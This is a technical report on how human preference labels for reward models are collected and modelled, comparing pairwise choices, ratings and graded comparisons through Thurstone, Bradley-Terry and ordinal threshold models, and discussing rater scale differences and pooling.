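# Pairwise choices and ratings as human preference labels, and what must be true of raters for their labels to be pooled

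## What raters are asked and what a reward model does with the answers

Developers use human judgements to steer language models towards answers that people find good. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, but that training alone does not make it follow instructions or keep to the truth. Developers can check the output of some tasks automatically, for example by running tests on a program, but many tasks have no such check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no rule can verify. So developers show people samples of a model's output, ask for a judgement, and train a second model, called the *reward model*, to predict how people would judge further samples. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which developers use to train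 or steer the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The method relies on the fact that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can write down rules for it, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out at the start of their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Nobody has to define a good story, but someone must still decide what to ask the rater, and the form of the question limits what the answer can contain.

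### From one label to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is an early and well-documented case. It describes training models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for advice before his first ever date, which is the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days ago, they will cycle to the beach, and he is nervous. The paper prints two machine-written summaries. Summary A mentions the beach and the girl he met a few days ago, and includes questions about what to bring and what to do. Summary B mentions that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous and excited, but leaves out that the two have already met.

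Suppose a rater receives this pair. Under the project's procedure, she first reads the summaries without the post and writes down what she thinks each one means. This reveals ambiguities she might miss after reading the post. She then reads the post and marks, on a nine-point scale, how confident she is that one summary is better than the other. Suppose she leans towards B.

The reward model starts as a copy of a summarising model, with a new final layer that outputs one number. It scores A and B, and training adjusts it so that B's score rises relative to A's. This step uses only which summary she preferred, not how confident she was. The researchers used high-confidence labels separately, to decide which of several trained reward models to keep. After training on tens of thousands of such comparisons, the reward model can score summaries that no person has read.

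Stiennon and colleagues put the scores to two uses. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring summaries more likely in future. The quantity that the language model learns to maximise is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the post, y the summary and r the reward model's score. π is the probability that the model in training gives to that summary, and π₀ the probability that it gave before this training began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, with β as its weight. It is there partly because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of text, and its scores are less trustworthy outside them. The other use needs no further training: draw N summaries from the model, score them all, and keep the highest. The project ran this "best-of-N"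 filter with N from 8 up to 512.

Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to instructions of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes InstructGPT, for which about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and the researchers trained the reward model on these pairs. The contractors also rated the overall quality of individual responses from 1 to 7, but the researchers used those ratings to evaluate the finished models.

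Halpern and colleagues point out that when training pushes hard towards high scores, a slight difference in score between two responses can shift a large share of the language model's output from one to the other. Small errors in a reward model can therefore have large effects, which is a reason to care about exactly what the rater's answer contained.

### One pair, three formats

A developer could put the two beach summaries to the same rater in any of three ways.

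| Format | A possible answer | What the answer contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | B is better | Which response wins | By how much, and whether either is any good |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A rough level for each response | Any difference too small to cross a category |
| Graded comparison | B is slightly better | Which response wins, and roughly by how much | Whether either is any good |

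One person could sincerely give all three of these answers without contradiction. A similar pattern appears in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, for which Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings and graded comparisons of the same pairs of responses. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. The paper takes this as a sign that comparisons distinguish responses more finely than ratings do. That probably explains much of the result, but raters comparing two whole responses may also consider things, such as formatting, that a helpfulness score need not reflect.

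The two comparative formats don't record how good the responses are, so a choice between two excellent summaries and a choice between two terrible ones produce the same label. In both HelpSteer projects, Wang and colleagues handled the worst cases by adding the option "Neither response is valid", which let raters make a crude absolute judgement within a comparative task. In the later project, they dropped every pair for which even one rater had chosen that option.

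Designers also have to decide whether to allow ties. HelpSteer2-Preference forced a choice to stop raters from staying neutral. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, offered five options from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture on RLHF practice, Lambert compares a five-point scale with a tie to an eight-point scale without one and notes that the choice changes the data. Much of the detail is then lost before training because, by Lambert's account, almost everyone reduces the answers to a chosen and a rejected response and keeps any ratings separately.

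### What makes a choice concrete

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) gives the usual reason comparisons are popular, which is that researchers assume people find them easier than absolute scores. Testing that assumption requires measuring how people perform in each format, but the formats clearly differ in what the rater has to supply.

In a pairwise choice, the rater judges two summaries against each other. The rater of the beach summaries can ask whether it matters more that this is a first date or that the two have met. When rating a single summary, she has to decide for herself what a 4 looks like and how much worse a 3 is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) observes that raters often do not know how to put a number on a response, even on a short scale. Written rubrics only partly solve this. Stiennon and colleagues, who used seven-point ratings to evaluate their summaries,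 described a 1 for overall quality as terrible, a 4 as okay but in need of significant improvement, and a 7 as excellent. They left raters to interpret 2, 3, 5 and 6. For accuracy, they capped the score at 5 for any summary with an invented detail, however small, and referred raters who were confused about the 6 to a list of frequently asked questions.

Ratings and choices differ less than this suggests. A rating is also a judgement of an actual response, so both methods benefit if people recognise quality better than they define it. The raters in HelpSteer2-Preference saw both responses when they rated each one, so they could compare them too. Choices also still need a criterion. The summary project gave its raters six (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style), told them that the earlier ones weigh more, and acknowledged that no hard rule settled the trade-offs. Raters can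 mean different things by "better", just as they can by "helpful". But with pairwise choices, they don't need to agree on how good a response must be to earn each number on a scale.

### Ordinal, cardinal and Likert

The word *ordinal* means different things in different fields and papers. In statistics, an ordinal answer is one from a set of ordered categories that may not be equally spaced. A 1-to-5 rating is the standard example, and HelpSteer2-Preference follows this usage when it calls ratings "ordinal annotations". *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* instead uses the word for binary comparisons and calls numerical feedback *cardinal*. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), ordinal feedback means an answer on a graded scale between two responses, and a plain binary choice is the special case with two grades.

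Calling a rating cardinal suggests that the gap between 2 and 3 equals the gap between 4 and 5, an assumption statisticians avoid by calling it ordinal. The term "Likert scale" can also cause confusion, because Stiennon and colleagues use it for ratings of a single summary, while Lambert uses it for graded comparisons between two responses.

To avoid these problems, the rest of this report uses the plain terms in the table. In a *pairwise choice*, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. In a *rating*, the rater places a single response in one of several ordered categories. A *graded comparison* is a pairwise choice in which the rater also says how much better the chosen response is.

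### Latent scores and pooling

A rater who picks B does not report a number for either summary. To turn her choice into scores, a statistical model assumes that each response has a *latent score*, an unobserved number that raters' answers reveal imperfectly. In the general form that Halpern and colleagues give, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another rises with the difference between their latent scores. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual one for reward models, specifies exactly how it rises. Ratings can come from the same kind of latent score if each rater has thresholds that separate one rating from the next, such as a score above which a 3 becomes a 4.

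A reward model has to allow for error in its labels, because people do not always give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, where choosing at random would give about 50%. The sample is small, and people's tastes on the subject may well be unsettled. The "slightly better" answers were also unstable enough that the paper's later tests of models used only the "much better" ones. Still, a reward model that treated every label as correct would be fitting a good deal of random variation.

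The latent score is still an assumption. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the idea that all preferences can be quantified and measured among the premises RLHF inherited. One number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. In the beach example, anyone who scores both summaries on a single scale has already decided how much a first date counts relative to a festival meeting.

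The discussion so far has involved one rater, but real datasets have many. For example, over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions contributed to HelpSteer3-Preference. *Pooling* means fitting one set of scores to all their labels as if a single person had given them. Halpern and colleagues describe the view behind pooling as one in which raters are interchangeable and, when they conflict, are noisy observers of one common truth.

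Pooling can hide disagreement between raters. In both OpenAI projects, most comparisons went to a single rater, so the data rarely show whether a second rater would have disagreed. Disagreement was common where the researchers could check, with InstructGPT's raters agreeing with each other about 73% of the time. The HelpSteer projects instead collected three to five answers per pair and averaged the three closest together, discarding the pair if even those were too far apart. For example, one pair in HelpSteer2-Preference received answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3, on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". It was discarded because the closest three answers span four points. Wang and colleagues report agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters agree perfectly. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw answers to 0.878 after they applied this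 filter and also removed pairs whose average was zero. Much of the agreement in the released data is therefore a result of the selection. The later HelpSteer paper says that a large spread suggests either that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important, but the filter does not distinguish between these two very different situations.

Whether pooling is harmless depends on whether raters disagree because some made mistakes or because their preferences differ. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters to apply the researchers' own standard, and taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if much of the disagreement came from mistakes in applying that standard. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked participants which answer they themselves would prefer to receive. Two people can answer that question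 differently without either making a mistake, and an average of their answers may not describe either person's preference.

This leaves two separate questions. The first is whether a pairwise choice, a rating or a graded comparison most accurately captures what a rater thinks. The second is what must be true across raters before their answers can be combined into one set of scores. Raters might need to share a criterion, or at least rank the responses in the same order from worse to better. A weaker condition is that they see the responses as lying in the same space, but each has a different ideal point, the position in that space they like best. A format could measure each rater's views accurately and still produce a pooled score that doesn't match any rater's preferences.

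## How pairwise choices are turned into scores

A single choice does not show how far apart two responses are, so models that turn choices into scores estimate the distance from repeated choices. If raters pick A over B 95 times in 100, A is probably much better, and if they pick it 55 times, the two are close. These models therefore depend on raters being somewhat inconsistent. If every rater always chose A, the data would show that A is better but not by how much.

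### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a model of this kind in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. It applies to handwriting specimens, lifted weights and anything else that people can judge as having more or less of some quality. Each time an observer looks at a specimen, it evokes an impression somewhere on a scale. The impression varies, so the same page of handwriting can look a little better on one day than on another. When comparing two specimens, the observer chooses the one that evokes the higher impression at that moment.

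Let u_A and u_B be the centres of the two distributions of impressions. These are the latent scores. Let d_A and d_B be the spreads (standard deviations), and ρ the correlation between the two impressions within one comparison. Thurstone spaced the scale so that impressions follow a normal distribution. The difference between two impressions is then normal as well, with mean u_A − u_B and variance d_A² + d_B² − 2ρd_Ad_B. A wins whenever that difference is above zero, so

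P(A beats B) = Φ[(u_A − u_B) / √(d_A² + d_B² − 2ρd_Ad_B)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Nobody can solve this as it stands, because every new pair brings its own unknown correlation. Thurstone therefore described five "cases" with different simplifying assumptions. Case V, the simplest, sets the correlation to zero and makes all the spreads equal. The square root becomes √2 times the common spread, and if that spread is the unit of the scale, the law reduces to

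P(A beats B) = Φ[(u_A − u_B) / √2]

To get scores from the data, one finds the z for which Φ(z) equals the observed proportion and multiplies it by 1.4142.

Assuming equal spreads can distort the scores. Suppose A's centre lies 0.74 units above B's. With both spreads at 1, A wins 70% of the time. If B is ambiguous and its spread is 2, A wins only 63% of the time, and Case V would give a smaller difference in quality even though the centres haven't moved. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling. His later paper *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* offers a criterion for choosing between Case V and a version with unequal spreads.

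In its basic form, the law describes one observer who judges the same pair many times. Thurstone extended it to a group in which each person judges each pair once, and he used Case V this way in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. With a group, the normal distribution becomes an assumption about people rather than just a way of spacing the scale. Thurstone thought the assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of the specimen. Reward models use the group version, so they also depend on raters not being split in this way (discussed in a later section).

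### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward-model loss

The model that reward models normally use has a different origin. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. If the latent score u is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

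P(A beats B) = σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. The score difference equals the log odds that A wins, which is the logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, treat Thurstone's model and Bradley and Terry's as members of one family, in which the probability of a win is a rising function of the score difference divided by the amount of noise. Thurstone's function is the cumulative normal curve, and Bradley and Terry's is the logistic. Thurstone's account of varying impressions also leads to Bradley and Terry's model if the impressions follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, instead of a normal one.

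A reward model replaces the separate score for each item with a function r(x, y) that computes a score from the text of prompt x and response y. For a pair in which the rater chose y₁ over y₂, training minimises

loss = −log σ[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for pairwise data in RLHF. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. The strength of each correction equals the probability the model gave to the rater choosing the other response, so training concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong.

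Minimising this loss gives the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation. If 70 of 100 raters choose A over B, the total loss is lowest when σ(u_A − u_B) is 0.70. Raising A's score beyond that point increases the loss on the 30 choices of B by more than it reduces the loss on the 70 choices of A.

A reward model is rarely trained on 100 choices about the same pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, where 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is too little for any method to estimate a separate score for each response. A reward model can still be trained on this data because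 it scores all responses with the same network, so comparisons of different pairs with similar features serve as repeated trials. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a network trained this way recovers the true score differences. The proof assumes that true scores exist, that they change smoothly with the features of the text, and that there are few pairs in which raters would almost always choose the same response.

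The randomness also comes from a different source. In the version that Sun and colleagues spell out, each response has one fixed true score, and each rater adds a personal bias and then chooses with complete consistency. The logistic curve describes how those biases vary between people, whereas Thurstone was modeling a single observer who varied from day to day. The formula is the same for both kinds of variation, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

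### What the models predict about a third pair

Suppose raters compare summaries of the same post, choosing A over B in 70 of 100 comparisons and B over C in 60 of 100. Nobody has compared A with C. Both models estimate how often raters would choose A over C by converting the two proportions into distances, adding the distances, and converting the sum back into a proportion.

| | Observed | Thurstone, Φ⁻¹(p) | Bradley-Terry, log[p / (1 − p)] |
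|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.5244 | 0.8473 |
| B over C | 60% | 0.2533 | 0.4055 |
| A over C (sum) | none | 0.7777 | 1.2528 |
| Predicted share for A over C | | 78.2% | 77.8% |

Case V multiplies every distance by √2, but this factor cancels when the summed distance is converted back to a probability. Under Bradley-Terry, one can also multiply the odds. Multiplying 7 to 3 by 3 to 2 gives 7 to 2, or seven wins in nine.

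The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models make such similar predictions that only a huge experiment could tell them apart, but they diverge when one option almost always wins. If A beat B 99% of the time and B beat C 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry would predict that C beats A about once in 10,000 comparisons, and Thurstone's model about once in 600,000.

More importantly, all models based on score differences share a property called strong stochastic transitivity, as Fang and colleagues explain. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two observed rates. In this example, A must win at least 70% of its comparisons with C.

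Suppose 100 raters then compare A with C and split 50 to 50. This result is about 3.5 standard errors from the Bradley-Terry prediction, even allowing for sampling error in all three proportions, so chance is a poor explanation. No single set of scores can reproduce all three results. Raters may have judged the first two pairs on accuracy but A and C on length, because those two differ so much in length. Or the raters may fall into groups with different tastes.

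The fitting procedure would still return scores. With 100 comparisons per pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives B and C the same score and A a score 0.41 higher. It predicts that raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 50%. Each prediction differs from the observed rate by 10 percentage points, and the scores no longer show the raters' preference for B over C. In a pure cycle like rock-paper-scissors, the fit gives all three the same score.

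This kind of failure is easy to miss. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, and the model has to reproduce all 45 with nine free score differences. The poor fit would show up in repeated labels on many overlapping pairs, but it is almost impossible to detect when each pair has only one label. Rankings also hide it. When an InstructGPT contractor ranked several responses at once, the pairs extracted from that ranking could not contain a cycle, even if the contractor would have produced one by judging each pair separately.

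### What choices leave open

Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The scale therefore has no natural zero, so analysts set one by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero. The unit depends on how noisy the raters' choices are. Under Bradley-Terry, a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater picks the higher-scored response. If raters became more consistent, the estimated differences would grow even though the responses being compared stayed the same.

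Raters nearly always compare responses to the same prompt. In that case, adding a different constant to a reward model's scores for each prompt, so that r(x, y) becomes r(x, y) + c(x), does not change the loss.

A high score from pairwise choices means only that a response beats its rivals, which may all be bad. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds an "outside option" so that raters can reject the responses on offer. That option's score becomes the zero point for the prompt, and a response that scores above zero is acceptable. Absolute quality can also matter for training. *AIR* (2025) compared sets of preference pairs with similar gaps between the chosen and rejected responses but different overall quality. Language models trained on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 did 9.35 points better across benchmarks than models trained on pairs whose chosen response scored 6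 or less. The researchers could sort the pairs this way only because each response had been scored individually, not just compared with another.

Second, the scores of responses to different prompts are not strictly comparable. This is harmless for many uses. Best-of-N picks among responses to one prompt, and in reinforcement learning, adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change which behaviour is best. But comparability matters when a developer filters a dataset by keeping the highest-scoring responses across all prompts.

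Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much. They took HelpSteer responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4 and kept the 30% with the highest reward-model scores. For the six main reward models, the selected responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This didn't change the order of responses within each prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models.

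The two largest falls were in models trained on pairwise choices, so the levels of their scores across prompts must have held useful information, even though their loss function does not constrain those levels. The features that distinguish good from bad answers within a prompt probably also do so, to some extent, between prompts, but this is a by-product of training that can't be relied on. In a separate experiment with small models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that Bradley-Terry training led to a selection rated 0.18 points lower than did training that also matched each prompt's average rating.

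### Why comparisons must be connected

The comparisons form a graph in which each response is a dot and a line joins any two responses that raters have compared. If a path of lines joins every dot to every other, the graph is connected, and all the score differences can in principle be worked out. For example, A and C need no direct comparison if raters have compared both with B. But if A and B answer one prompt, C and D answer another, and raters never compare responses across the two prompts, adding the same amount to the scores of C and D doesn't change the fit, so the difference between A's score and C's can't be determined.

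Without the shared network, the graph behind a reward model would be thousands of disconnected parts, one for each prompt. The network links them through common features, but the link is only as good as those features. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Nothing in that dataset supports comparing a poem's score with a program's.

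Connection alone does not guarantee finite scores. If A has won every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so A has no finite estimate. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that the scores are finite if and only if, however the responses are divided into two groups, some response in each group has beaten one in the other. When the data fail this test, analysts can add a penalty on large scores or a prior distribution that pulls scores towards the centre.

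When raters compare only responses to the same prompt, their choices don't determine the gap between scores for different prompts. An obvious remedy is to have raters compare responses across prompts. Sun and colleagues recommend this, partly because such responses tend to differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to identify. In their experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons outperformed those trained on same-prompt comparisons, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. However, the experiments used an existing reward model with added noise in place of human raters. A person asked to choose between a poem and a program might reasonably ask what the question means. A reward model can always score both, but if it learned from choices within prompts, its training did not determine the gap between those scores either.

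### Ties

Neither Thurstone's law nor the Bradley-Terry model allows the answer "about the same". The easiest solution is to discard ties, but this can lose much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which used a fixed set of rules to compare answers, began with 3,600 comparisons and kept 1,220. Another shortcut, common in chatbot rankings, counts a tie as half a win for each side.

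Two older models treat the tie as an outcome with its own probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes both. In the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, a judge cannot separate two items whose difference falls below a threshold t. With Δ for the difference in latent scores,

P(A wins) = σ(Δ − t), P(B wins) = σ(−Δ − t)

and the remainder is the probability of a tie. In Davidson's model of 1970, the three outcomes have weights e^(u_A), e^(u_B) and ν·e^((u_A + u_B)/2), and each probability is that outcome's share of the total. The number ν sets how common ties are. In both models, ties become more likely as the scores get closer.

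In Davidson's model, the odds of A winning rather than B are the same whether or not raters can declare a tie, but in the Rao-Kupper model they change. Whether it is safe to discard ties or count them as half-wins therefore depends on which model is right. Suppose A would win 70% of the time if raters had to choose, and about 21% of answers are ties when they don't have to. If Davidson's model is right, discarding ties recovers the 70%, and counting them as half-wins gives 66%. If the Rao-Kupper model is right, discarding ties gives 74%, and counting them as half-wins gives 69%.

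There is little evidence on which model of ties suits human raters. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted worse than the simple shortcuts, but the ties in its data came from a rule for declaring two algorithms' results equivalent. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties helps reward learning, and lists the lack of human-labelled data with ties as a limitation. Projects that force a choice, as HelpSteer2-Preference did, don't have to model ties, but some of their labels will be nearly random.

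### Probabilities, or only the right order?

Sun and colleagues question whether a reward model needs to get the probability of each choice right, which is the purpose of the methods above. They argue that a model used to find the best response only has to put responses in the right order, a requirement they call order consistency. Changing the scores in a way that preserves their order leaves the winner of a best-of-N selection unchanged. Bradley-Terry training can achieve order consistency, but it also involves the harder problem of predicting how often raters will agree.

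One alternative splits each pair into two separate examples, with the chosen response labelled "won" and the rejected response labelled "lost". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from a single response, and its log odds of "won" become the reward. Developers can use almost any classification method, including decision trees. Because the classifier estimates how often a response would beat a random opponent, the method depends on opponents being more or less random. A good response compared only with better ones would be labelled "lost" every time.

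The researchers compared the two approaches on two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using six language models and simulated raters with error rates from 5% to 38%. They used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels may seldom be that accurate, given how often InstructGPT's raters disagreed, although disagreement is not the same as error. The simulation also gave every response one true score, so it could not test how well either method works when raters have different preferences.

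The argument is convincing for best-of-N but weaker for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Stiennon and colleagues used. Under that objective, the ideal model multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. The distances between scores therefore matter as well as the order. If three responses start out equally likely and β is 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the highest-scoring response a probability of 67%. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 preserve the order but raise that probability to more than 99.9%. The distances come from how often raters disagreed and from the curve assumed for their disagreement.

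## How ratings are turned into scores, and why raters' scales differ

Ratings can supply the absolute judgement that pairwise choices lack, because each rater judges all the responses on her own scale. However, one rater's 4 may be another rater's 2. Turning ratings into scores therefore requires estimating both how good each response is and where each rater draws the line between one rating and the next.

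### The threshold model

The standard model, which the statistician Peter McCullagh set out in general form in 1980, assumes, as Thurstone's does, that a rater's impression of a response equals its latent score u plus some random noise. Her thresholds divide the scale into categories, and she reports the category in which her impression falls. A five-point scale needs four thresholds, t₁ to t₄, in rising order. The probability that she gives a rating of k or lower is

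P(rating ≤ k) = F(t_k − u)

where F is the cumulative distribution of the noise. The probability that she gives exactly k is

P(rating = k) = F(t_k − u) − F(t_(k−1) − u)

with t₀ set to minus infinity and t₅ to plus infinity. If the noise is logistic, this is the ordered logit model, and if it is normal, the ordered probit model.

A strict rater might have thresholds of 0, 0.8, 1.5 and 2. Without noise, she always gives a response A with a score of 1.0 a 3, because 1.0 lies between 0.8 and 1.5. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, she gives it a 3 about 70% of the time, a 2 about 25% and a 4 about 5%.

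A reward model's output r(x, y) can take the place of u. For a response that received rating z, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the loss as

loss = −log [F(t_z − r(x, y)) − F(t_(z−1) − r(x, y))]

Training adjusts the thresholds along with the network, so nobody has to decide in advance how far a 3 is from a 4. The same method works for graded comparisons if the thresholds apply to score differences. A later section covers this case.

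As with pairwise choices, adding 5 to every score doesn't change the fit, as long as the thresholds also go up by 5. But with ratings, adding a different constant for each prompt does change the fit, because the same thresholds apply to all prompts. Ratings therefore determine how scores compare across prompts, provided that raters use the same thresholds for a poem as for a program.

### Treating ratings as equally spaced numbers

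Researchers often skip the thresholds and either average the ratings as if they were ordinary measurements or train a network to minimise the squared difference between its output and the rating. Both methods assume that the categories are equally wide. But the strict rater's 2 covers 0.8 units of the latent scale and their 4 covers 0.5, while their 1 and 5 have no outer limit.

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) looked at articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data used a metric model, which treats ratings as numbers on an equally spaced scale. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce differences that don't exist, miss real ones, and reverse the order of two groups.

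Average ratings can reverse the order of two responses even when the thresholds are evenly spaced. Suppose the thresholds are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Raters' impressions of response C average 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their impressions of response D average 4.3 with a standard deviation of 2, because D is an ambitious answer that raters disagree about. C's average rating is 4.00 and D's is 3.85, even though D has the higher latent score. This happens because the scale stops at 5, so impressions of D far above 5 are still recorded as 5, while most of the low ones fall within the scale. A threshold model can correct for this if it estimates a separate spread for each response. A model that assumes one common spread may also get the order wrong.

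Treating ratings as equally spaced numbers also wastes data. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, fitted threshold models to six sets of ratings of machine-written text. They then simulated experiments comparing two systems and counted how often each method of analysis detected the difference. The threshold model did about as well with 50 texts as the model that assumes equal spacing did with 100. However, they generated the simulated ratings from a threshold model, which gave that method an advantage, so the gain could be smaller if real raters behave differently.

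### One strict rater and one lenient rater

So far, everyone has had the same thresholds. Suppose instead that the strict rater gives A a 3. Response B is worse, with a score of 0.5, but a lenient rater with thresholds −2, −1, 0 and 0.4 gives it a 5. Pooling the two ratings puts B two points ahead. This mistake comes from the raters' different thresholds rather than from noise. If both raters' noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, B still gets the higher rating about 95% of the time.

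The picture changes if both raters see both responses.

| | Strict rater | Lenient rater | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (score 1.0) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B (score 0.5) | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |

Now leniency raises both averages, and the averages rank the responses correctly. Only the strict rater distinguishes the two responses, because that rater has a threshold at 0.8, between their scores. The lenient rater's thresholds all lie below both scores, so she gives both responses a 5.

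Few projects can afford to have every rater score every response. Assigning responses to raters at random is cheaper, though any one comparison may still be wrong. Suppose response A is slightly better than response B. If a lenient rater scores A and a harsh rater scores B, A might receive a 5 and B a 2, which is the right order with an exaggerated gap. If the raters swapped responses, B might score higher. Across a large dataset, random assignment keeps leniency from favouring a particular kind of response, so a reward model can learn to treat it as noise. Without random assignment, the model can learn the raters' habits. If the lenient raters handle all the poetry, for example, it will learn to score poems too highly.

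### Response styles and the crowded top

Psychologists call a person's habitual way of using a scale a response style. *Validity of Three IRT Models* lists four: tending to agree, to disagree, to choose the extreme categories, and to choose the middle one. The first two apply to questionnaires that ask people whether they agree with statements. When people rate the quality of a response, the nearest equivalents are leniency and strictness. Each style amounts to a different placement of the thresholds, as the following invented raters show.

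| Rater | Thresholds | Rating at −0.5 | Rating at 0.5 | Rating at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0, 0.8, 1.5, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Lenient | −2, −1, 0, 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Extreme | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Midpoint | −2.5, −1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These raters agree perfectly about which responses are better, yet their ratings of the same response differ by up to three points.

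Research suggests that response styles are fairly stable over time and across questionnaires, so collecting more ratings from the same person doesn't average out that person's style. Response styles affect average ratings, and *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?* notes that they also typically inflate the covariances between questions. If the same lenient raters score both helpfulness and correctness, for instance, the two qualities will look more closely related than they are.

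One precaution is to use a scale with four or six points, which has no middle category. According to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, studies have found that this reduces extreme answers and automatic agreement as well as use of the midpoint. The drawback is that a rater who finds a response middling has to rate it above or below the middle.

A rater can use the scale in an unusual way and still judge well. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) separate scale use from judgment in ratings of how harmful AI-generated content is. They check whether a rater's higher scores go with a higher chance that the content is a real violation, according to trained raters or the rest of the crowd, and whether she scores violations higher than safe content. The extreme rater in the table would do well on the second check, but she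 hardly uses the middle of the scale to show finer differences.

If most responses are good enough for a 5, ratings cannot separate them. This gets worse as language models improve, because more of their responses pass the threshold for a 5. The boundary between a 4 and a 5 can also be unclear. *GANDR* (2026) compared two human raters with an AI judge on 120 legal answers. The humans agreed closely with each other but differed from the judge over what separates a 4 from a 5. Merging the two categories raised exact agreement to 86% and changed no pass or fail decision. The merged scale is fine for checking whether answers are acceptable, but a reward model used to find the best answer needs the distinction between a 4 and a 5.

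### Correcting for raters' scales

The simplest correction is to standardise each rating by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that rater's ratings. This removes differences in level and spread, so it works perfectly if one rater's scale is just a shifted and stretched version of another's and the raters have seen equally good responses.

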